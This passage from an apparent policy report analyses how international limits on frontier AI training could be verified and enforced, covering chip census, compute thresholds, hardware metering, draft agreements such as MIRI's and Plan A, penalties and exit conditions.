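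Inspectors would also have to enter factories in China, which has begun to make notable AI chips. The draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically feasible because there are few factories, but they leave politics out of their analysis. China is building its own chip industry to escape American export controls, so it would find a rule that let foreigners stop its production one of the hardest parts of the draft to accept.

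### Finding the chips already in use

Companies already own millions of chips that no inspector has counted. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and has traced 15.7 million of them to specific companies. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be, and Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers sites with only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for the largest sites.

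With more work, investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s, someone who gathered them in one place could repeat a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about a month. But each H100 draws 700 watts, so the chips alone would need 700 megawatts. A site like that needs large power lines and cooling equipment, which are easy to see in satellite images.

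Smaller sites are harder to find because they look like ordinary commercial buildings and use similar amounts of electricity. Deliberate concealment makes them even harder to find. National authorities have better tools than foreign ones because they can demand declarations, read sales records, question technicians and send in the police. But a rival state will worry most about a site that the national authorities are hiding themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

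If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to find existing chips only once, because a hidden stock could not grow and AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years.

Response times could also help to show where chips are. In one proposal, a server sends a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. The check reveals only a rough location, so it is less intrusive than a site visit, but it can't find a chip whose owner has disconnected it.

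### How many chips inspectors could ignore

Inspectors can't search every building for a handful of chips, so an agreement has to define how many chips are few enough to ignore. Scher and colleagues set this threshold at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require supervision of runs above 10^22 FLOP.

Suppose an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that speed. Sixteen chips then perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP, and 100 times as long, about five years, to reach 10^24.

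Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore finish a training run that should be supervised in under three weeks, but would need five years to reach the banned size. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days for the first and two years for the second, assuming 50% utilization and a less precise number format in which the chip runs about twice as fast. The margin of safety depends heavily on such assumptions.

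The same calculation gives the time that other numbers of chips would need:

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The number of chips that can go unmonitored thus depends on the training ceiling and the delay that governments want to guarantee. If the ceiling were 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24, inspectors could ignore clusters of up to 1,600 chips without shortening the five-year delay. They could then concentrate on larger sites, which are easier to find. Setting a low ceiling to guard against dangerous models therefore makes the agreement harder to check.

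The calculation also assumes that owners can't combine many small clusters. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, a fast connection or a task. That rule will be harder to apply as developers learn to train over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards.

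### Telling training from other work

A data centre full of registered chips may be training a new model or answering questions with an old one. Governments could station inspectors inside, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at every commercial nuclear plant in the US, but the inspectors would have to rely on measurements because they can't tell what chips are computing by looking at them.

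Electricity meters give a rough indication of whether a site is training AI. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 150 kilowatts. But climate simulations and other scientific computing can produce similar loads, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Software can combine power use with other signals, such as network traffic and the load on processors and memory, to detect AI training. In tests that Ansari cites, classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. These are some of the few measured results in the field, but the operators were not trying to mislead anyone, and nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate disguise.

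Even with 95% accuracy, most of the software's alarms would be false if forbidden jobs were rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which 10 are forbidden, and the software judges 95% of both kinds correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs along with about 500 lawful ones, so only about one alarm in 50 would be correct. Inspectors could use the software to decide where to look, but they could not accuse a government on the basis of an alarm alone.

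Inspectors could also make training impractical by requiring slow cables between groups of chips. With the algorithms of 2025, chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run one, so the owner could still run models for customers. This would reveal almost nothing to a rival, but better methods of training over slow connections would make the restriction less effective.

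When no method gives enough assurance, the draft agreement would have the owner switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. That would be easy to check, but the owner would lose the lawful uses that made the chips worth buying.

### Comparing declarations with what the chips did

Suppose a company declares that its data centre spent the month answering customers' questions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check this claim without showing inspectors the questions or the answers.

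A device at the edge of the data centre would copy all the data going in and out, and reduce each batch to a hash, a short string of characters. Any change to the data produces a different hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from its hash. The company would keep the data and inspectors would receive only the hashes.

Inspectors would later pick some hashes at random, and the company would have to send the matching data to a separate secure facility. Computers there would confirm that the data fit the hashes, then rerun the declared work to check that it produced the same output. Inspectors would learn only whether the company had passed.

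Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a company had misreported one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much data had passed through the device.

Each side might suspect that the other had tampered with the device, so the design splits the light in the optical cables to give each side its own copy of the signals, which it can use to check the device's work. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose the result. Cankaya and colleagues argue that the two sides would then never have to trust the same processor, which matters because a spy agency could hide a flaw in a chip, and such a flaw is very hard to detect.

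Cankaya and colleagues have so far only simulated the system in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that clean up network traffic at that speed, so the gap is probably not a fundamental limit. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device within a few months.

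Two larger problems would remain. AI chips don't always give exactly the same output when they repeat a calculation, so an honest company could fail a strict comparison, while a looser one would make cheating easier. Newer software reduces these differences. The device also monitors only the cables it is attached to. Inspectors would have to check that the building had no other connections, and the device can't detect a forbidden run whose results stay inside.

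Under an older proposal, inspectors would check the training run itself. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals and log the data used between them. Inspectors could then pick one interval, repeat that part of the training on a computer both sides trust, and see whether they got the next copy. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit adapted this idea to government rules. He proposed that chips store hashes of the model, so that inspectors could catch an undeclared run by sampling some of the chips. Ansari thinks both ideas still need research before a treaty could rely on them.

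### Chips that keep their own records

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could reliably record their own activity. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, data traffic and power consumption. But Nvidia built these counters to help engineers find faults, and an owner could tamper with them to deceive inspectors.

Engineers have proposed two stronger designs. One would scatter about 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each allowing only a certain amount of computing before it needs a new digital licence. Ansari reports that the circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other would enclose the AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors everything the chip does. Opening the case would destroy the second processor's secret keys. Aarne and Petrie had this kind of chip in mind when they compared agreements based on reporting with agreements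 based on enforcement.

Neither design had a working prototype when researchers cited by Ansari reviewed the field. Published estimates of how well these chips would work are therefore mostly engineering judgement, though the review may be out of date.

Rivals would also have to trust the same chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals could examine an existing design together, develop a new one, or put two security processors in each device, one from each side, and have the device lock if the two disagreed. Doubling the security hardware might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which seems small compared with the cost of stationing inspectors in every data centre.

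Someone could still alter the chips during manufacture, so inspectors would have to watch the factories and take finished devices apart. If a factory altered 1,000 devices and inspectors examined one in every 1,000 it made, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one altered device. With 5,000 altered devices, the chance would be over 99%. Sampling is therefore more likely to catch a large scheme than a small one, and a large training run would need many altered devices.

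Hardware could enforce limits as well as report on compliance. In one scheme, a chip whose licence expired would fall to 1% of its normal speed. Whoever issued the licences could cripple another country's data centres by withholding them, including data centres that run hospitals and banks. A government might find this harder to accept than inspectors, who can only report what they find. Some proposals would require several governments to approve each shutdown, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out the details.

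### Better algorithms and stronger old models

Even perfect monitoring of training compute would become less effective each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, so the 16 unmonitored chips could train it in 67 days instead of five years. Two years later, they could train it in about a week.

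To preserve the original five-year delay, governments would have to cut the number of unmonitored chips by two-thirds every year. The limit would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to less than one after three, when inspectors would be looking for equipment that an individual can afford.

The trend is an average, and progress can be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. But small groups may be able to do less than the trend suggests, because the effect of some of the most important improvements depends on scale. A method that saves a lot of compute in a huge training run may save little on 16 chips.

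Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run. They can train an existing model a little further, use a large model to teach a smaller one, or let a model compute for longer before it answers. The draft agreement sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. A limit on training would not cover longer computation before an answer, because that involves no training.

To close that gap, inspectors would have to monitor how people use finished models, checking the content of their requests as well as the activity of the chips. This would expose far more private and commercial information. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous.

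### Limits on research

If better algorithms keep making a cap on compute less effective, governments might also have to restrict the research that produces them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such a restriction, but doesn't try to settle which research governments should forbid. He also worked on the draft agreement.

Research leaves fewer traces than a data centre does. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The draft agreement would let anyone own twice that capacity without monitoring.

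There are two reasons for some optimism. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster, which inspectors are more likely to know about. Second, Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, few enough for authorities to interview many of them.

Inspectors could use these two facts together to detect secret research. Suppose a secret team discovers a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster and then wants to use it in a large training run. If inspectors review the code of every run on the registered clusters, they may notice an unpublished method, which would be evidence of forbidden research even if nobody saw the research itself. An automated reviewer could limit what a rival learned about the rest of the code, but the inspectors would need proof that it had checked all of the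 code and that nobody had fooled it.

Governments could soonest use ordinary methods such as interviews, intelligence gathering and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards people who report financial crimes with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Surprise inspections are less proven, since no member of the chemical weapons treaty has ever used its right to demand one.

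Scher guesses that if governments criminalized frontier research, effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about 10% a year instead of by two-thirds. After five years, the 16 chips would still need nearly three years to match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today. A partly effective research ban could therefore keep a compute cap useful for much longer.

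That estimate assumes people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few human experts, so there would be fewer potential interviewees and whistleblowers.

Restrictions on research would also intrude more on domestic life than a limit on chips would. Inspectors might read researchers' code, monitor their work computers and review papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression. The powers would face constitutional objections in a democracy, but an authoritarian government might welcome them.

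### What is ready and what would take years

Ansari rates 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is much closer to use than a secure one.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, rough power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records, analysis of customs data |
| Needs engineering work | Chip registries, location checks by signal delay, classifiers that can withstand deliberate disguise |
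| Needs research | Secure meters on chips, proof of how a model was trained, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them with digital keys |

The measures that would help most with a treaty between rivals are among the least developed. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that chips with these meters would need another four years to become common enough. If companies started at the end of 2026, the chips would be common enough between 2032 and 2034. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful that engineers could add security devices to existing chips within one or two years of having a design, if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

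Waiting for better technology could also make limits harder to check. Factory monitoring works because only a few companies make the chips, and Ansari expects production to spread to more companies over roughly the same period. By the time chips have built-in monitoring, inspectors may have more factories to watch and more old chips to find.

Ansari argues that governments should aim for a system in which tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections, rather than wait for tamper-proof chips. Such a system would be enough if inspectors found the evidence before the violator gained a decisive lead. For a training run that takes three months, they would have to find it within weeks.

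An agreement signed before the new chips arrive would have to rely mainly on inspectors in data centres, with the option of switching off chips they could not check. Engineers could probably make that work at the largest declared sites. However, it would expose more to a rival than other arrangements, and that danger has prevented arms agreements before.

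## Draft agreements on AI training and how they would be enforced

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that depends on foreign inspectors in data centres, despite what they might see there. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, accept that governments aren't yet willing to adopt it. But its fifteen articles specify who would make decisions, who would punish violations and how a member could leave, so readers can check whether the parts would work together. Other proposals would require less of governments or rely on different means.

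### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about a thousandth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can predict how much compute makes a model dangerous and better algorithms will get more out of each FLOP.

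Training runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. Suppose an American university wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, which would take 100 H100 chips about a month. It would have to show inspectors all its code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and wait for written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The agreement's technical staff could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP, but either the United States or China could veto them.

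Members would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The deadline looks optimistic, because Scher and colleagues estimate in an appendix that authorities could register clusters of 100 chips by about day 100, but not clusters of 16 until the second year.

The research limits would cover hardware as well as training methods. Members would have to stop companies from designing more efficient AI chips or improving how chips are made, which would end most product development at Nvidia. Nobody could fund, teach or publish forbidden research. The closest precedent is an American law of 1946 that makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret as soon as it is produced, even by a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that law violates the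 right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from describing the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

### Who would decide

An executive council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would run the agreement. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical staff. In an emergency, the staff's director could change the compute limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Other countries in the agreement could join the council's discussions by invitation but could not vote, and amendments would take effect for everyone as soon as the United States and China agreed. Those two governments would therefore delegate very little authority, while other members, such as India or France, would give them something close to legislative authority.

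The need for consensus would also protect China and the United States from the agreement's penalties. Any member could request a surprise inspection, and the suspected site would have to open within 24 hours of the council's approval. But either country could veto an inspection on its own territory, because the draft makes no exception for a council member under suspicion. Either could also veto a finding that it had broken the rules. Until 1995, governments that lost a dispute under the GATT could block the ruling in the same way.

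The draft partly makes up for this. The United States and China would each verify compliance separately through their own intelligence services, and would receive all the data the technical staff collected. Inspectors already stationed at declared sites would stay there without a new vote. A veto would also look suspicious, although a rival can misread a refusal, as the United States did with Iraq.

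### Reaching the agreement in stages

MIRI's *Summary* describes how the two governments might work up to such a deal. They would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems, and notify each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits on training while testing inspection methods together.

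By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but neither was known to have promised to give notice of training runs. Each step of the gradual route gives governments useful information, even if the next one never comes. But the route takes time, and meanwhile companies add chips that inspectors will later have to find.

### Oversight instead of a ceiling

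A lighter agreement could allow training runs of any size, provided that developers tested their models and reduced the risks they found. The EU already places similar duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, without requiring them to get training runs approved. Under a similar agreement, two rival states could notify each other of runs above a threshold and exchange test results, while each kept the final decision about its own runs.

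Governments would find this much easier to accept, because they could still approve a training run they wanted. For the same reason, it would do little to end a race. A government that learned its rival was training a larger model would be better informed, but it would also have a stronger reason to start a larger run itself.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants AI development to continue slowly and in the open. In its fictional scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal, in which joint regulation means neither country has to worry that the other is cutting corners.

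*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists some of the terms. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, while those that serve customers would stay private. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability, so that no project gained an overwhelming lead.

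Under the MIRI draft, publishing a better training method could be a crime, whereas the AI Futures Project's Plan A would require publication. MIRI wants to stop progress itself, and each published method would make it easier to train a dangerous model on a smaller cluster. The AI Futures Project is more worried about progress that is secret or lopsided. Publication would help outside researchers spot unsafe practices, but it would also give the best methods to anyone with hidden chips. The United States would lose much of its lead.

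### Chips that can't practically train models

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed what they call a hardwired pause. Under the plan, which Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday outline in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, factories would stop making chips that can train large models and would make chips suited only to inference. The pause might last ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

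The new chips would restrict some operations that training needs, and manufacturers could set them up to run only approved models. In the strictest version, a manufacturer would build one model's parameters into the chip's circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because better models soon make them obsolete, which would not happen during a pause.

Inference-only chips could make inspections much less intrusive, because inspectors could check the type of chip without needing to know what it was computing. A similar visible difference made it easier to distinguish missiles from space rockets by satellite in the 1970s.

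The weak point is the stock of ordinary AI chips already in the world. If they are as fast as H100s, about 1% of the roughly 20 million could repeat a training run the size of Astra's in about five months. Writing in Mint, the same three authors acknowledge that the pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips, which they would phase out as new ones arrived. They also warn that the owners of the approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulated them. Even inference-only chips could somewhat help anyone breaking the pause, because developers use existing models to write some of the training data for new ones.

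### Conditions set by middle powers

Countries that train no large models could still decide which models their citizens may buy. The EU can already order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. A larger group of middle powers could, without American or Chinese consent, admit only models from companies that accepted a limit on their training worldwide.

Suppose a developer earned 30% of its revenue in those countries. Breaking the limit would pay if the larger model raised its revenue elsewhere by more than about 43%. The threat of losing those sales might restrain a company that expected only a modest improvement from its next model, but not one that expected to get far ahead of its competitors. Governments that wanted a model for their armed forces would hardly care about foreign sales. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs, which it has imposed on its partners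 over smaller disputes.

### How fast a penalty has to work

A government that openly broke the MIRI agreement with 100,000 H100s could pass the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within about seven hours, before any other state could respond. The draft gives an accused member five days to explain itself and another day to open a suspected site. In those six days, the same chips could perform about 2×10^25 FLOP, which is roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 but only about 2% of what Astra needed. The procedure would therefore be too slow to enforce the draft's own ceiling, but it could interrupt a run at the 2026 frontier if somebody had the power to stop it.

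| Penalty | Who would act | Speed | Likely effect on the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Any government, or a whistleblower | Days | Small |
| Loss of benefits | Other members | Weeks to months | Small |
| Denial of chips | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea | Years, because installed chips keep working | Little on the United States, shrinking on China |
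| Sanctions | Coalitions of trading partners | Months to years | Costly to both sides |
| Resumed competition | The rival | Days to restart, months to catch up | Strong, if the rival is close behind |
| Sabotage or force | The rival's spies or armed forces | Hours, after long preparation | Could stop a project, at the risk of nuclear war |

### Publicity and lost benefits

Even if a government publishes an accusation within days, the accused can deny it for years, as the Soviet Union did over its Krasnoyarsk radar. Proving that a prohibited training run took place would also require better evidence than a satellite photograph. The MIRI draft therefore tries to attract whistleblowers by cancelling any contract that forbids them to speak and by offering asylum to them and their families. This would probably work better against companies, whose employees can resign and talk to journalists, than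 against a secret military project.

MIRI also proposes incentives to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and rich members would help poor ones pay for monitoring. Non-members could not sell AI services to members. A country with no large data centres of its own would lose useful benefits if it were expelled. The United States would lose almost nothing, because its companies control most of the world's AI compute. China also has less to lose, because it has its own chips and models.

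### Denial of chips and sanctions

Suppliers could stop chip shipments quickly, but a violator would still have the chips it had installed, so a cutoff would affect its next training run more than its current one. Cutoffs work best against states that never had many chips. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no outsider could make competitive AI hardware, and the chips outsiders already owned would gradually wear out.

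American experience suggests that restrictions on access to AI hardware can be evaded. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia-equipped servers in Thailand. Taiwan indicted nine people over the smuggling of servers to China.

Sellers can also attach conditions to chips, which would create some of a treaty's duties without a treaty. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes a draft American rule from early 2026. Foreign buyers of up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments, and buyers of up to 200,000 might have had to accept visits by American officials. Some small buyers could have avoided a licence by agreeing to software that stops chips from linking into clusters.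 The Commerce Department issued a statement on tiered licences in March and revoked the rule just over a week later, after the AI industry objected.

Nobody could deny chips to the United States in the same way. The Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in production, but both rely on American military protection.

The UN Security Council can't impose sanctions on the United States or China, because each has a veto. Other states could impose them together, but they would damage their own trade, and China could stop exporting minerals that their industries need. MIRI cites the heavy sanctions on North Korea as a model for dealing with countries that don't join, but those sanctions did not make even a small, poor country give up its nuclear weapons.

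### Resumed competition

If either China or the United States broke the agreement, the other could restart its own training without asking anyone. This is the only penalty short of violence that either could impose quickly. Its effectiveness depends on how well each country has preserved its ability to compete in AI development. Under the MIRI draft, companies would have dissolved their frontier research teams, so a country that had complied would take longer to respond. Under Plan A, both sides would still have working teams and current methods.

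As in Gan's model, the threat also becomes less believable if a government fears the race too much to restart it.

### Sabotage and force

The MIRI draft would let any member sabotage, seize or bomb another state's AI facilities as a last resort, whether or not that state had joined. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way anyway and that written rules would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely.

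The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme is cited as a precedent for enforcing such agreements. A computer worm, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. A large data centre would probably be an easier target than an underground enrichment plant, since it stands in the open and depends on power lines.

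But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It is hard to believe that an American president would let China destroy a data centre in Texas because a treaty described the attack as protective, or that Xi would accept an American attack on a data centre in China. The clause would be most credible against weak states, which could reasonably object that the two strongest members had given themselves permission to attack others.

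Plan A proposes two ways to make it less dangerous to disable or destroy a rival's chips. Each country could hold a switch that disabled chips its rival had installed after the deal, or each could build its new data centres in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could wreck the data centres without bloodshed. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, seven-eighths of it would fall under this arrangement after three years, but chips installed before the deal would stay outside it. Companies would also have to invest billions in data centres that a foreign government could disable during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

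### Treaty or something less

A formal treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join the Democrats if every senator were present. Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did for the WTO in 1994. This route might need only four Republican senators, given the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold. A president can also make some agreements on his own authority, or make a political promise that isn't legally binding.

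A treaty would reassure China less than one might expect, because US presidents have left treaties without a Senate vote. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty this way, and Donald Trump from the INF Treaty, although the Senate had approved both.

Domestic law could matter more than the form of the agreement. A new president could drop an international promise in a day but would need Congress to repeal a statute. The Trump administration used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market, but a president acting alone would struggle to ban private training runs, make research a crime or close a chip factory. Scher and colleagues note that Congress passed a separate law in 1998 to apply the chemical weapons ban to American companies. They also suggest that the government could take over chips under its constitutional power to acquire private property, though it would have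 to pay the owners.

A limit that changes over time may also be hard to enforce in the United States. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions the Montreal Protocol's members made after Congress had put the treaty into effect were not enforceable as American law. Congress might therefore have to act each time the AI council lowered the ceiling, unless the original law allowed for such changes.

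In China, the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies treaties, and it follows the Communist Party's leadership, so Xi could secure approval quickly and reverse it just as easily.

### When the limits should end

Most proposals treat a cap as temporary but seldom explain how governments would know when to lift it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked to earlier arms and environmental treaties for guidance and found none that defined success. Their exit clauses mainly cover members that want to leave early. He then rated several possible conditions for raising a compute ceiling.

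| Condition | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

If governments set a fixed date for the limit to end, companies could prepare for a burst of training that day. If they first required a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. If they waited for a joint project, a country whose participation was essential could hold up the others.

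Finke rates progress in safety as the best measure, but researchers have not agreed on how to test it. He describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had lifted a cap after the first result would have done so too soon.

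Finke therefore recommends that governments impose the cap for five years and create an organisation to work out conditions for relaxing it during that time. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. This would make the cap easier to accept, since no government would be committing itself for decades. But a member that wanted to race could reject every proposal, refuse the extension and wait for the cap to expire.

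The MIRI draft has no end date, and its limits stay until both the United States and China agree to relax them. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have a record of several years of solving AI control problems, there is broad agreement that their methods work, and there is strong protection against misuse. They expect this could take decades.

The two proposals also differ on early withdrawal. Finke would let a member withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up, and a company has built a frontier data centre in about four months. If no outsider could do this, he would omit the clause. Under international law, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or circumstances have changed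 fundamentally.

MIRI's draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year the state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and the other members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. A state that left to race toward superintelligence would have little reason to give up that hardware first. The year's notice would still help the remaining members, because a refusal to comply would give them early warning.

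### Objections and replies

Many Americans expect that the United States would obey an agreement and China would cheat. American companies have to deal with journalists, courts and employees who leak information, while a Chinese military laboratory could keep a secret more easily. Chinese officials could raise a similar objection by citing the American record on trade agreements. MIRI proposes that each side count the other's chips and gather its own intelligence, so that neither has to trust the other. This proposal is fairly convincing for very large training runs, which need equipment that is hard to hide, but much weaker for research, which a small team can do on a few chips.

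Critics also disagree about which country an agreement would favour. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its technological lead under their draft. A Chinese official might reply that the draft would preserve that lead. Both could be right, because the draft treats new and existing models differently. Everyone would face the same low limit on training new models, so American companies would lose most of the advantage of owning more chips for training. But each country could go on using its existing models, and the United States would start with better ones and far more chips to run them on. An agreement signed when the two countries' models were closer in ability would favour the United States less in this respect.

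A third worry is that the agreement would concentrate too much power, since governments would track researchers, approve training methods and control access to chips. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, the resulting power might rest with between one and ten people. They propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers and shared control between countries. Their comparison assumes that superintelligence is near and that its owner could control it. A reader who doubts either assumption will see the new surveillance powers as the larger danger.

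An agreement to limit training would deprive people of whatever better AI might have brought them, including new medicines and cheaper services. Under the MIRI draft, they could still use existing models, and researchers could build specialised systems for tasks such as drug discovery. Some supporters of AI development would prefer to continue until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues answer that a later agreement would have to police how people use models as well as how they train them, because some models might by then be able to do AI research. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not yet speed up such research enough to matter. The draft would allow people to keep using every model trained before it takes effect, so that judgement would also have to be true of Astra and any successors trained by then.
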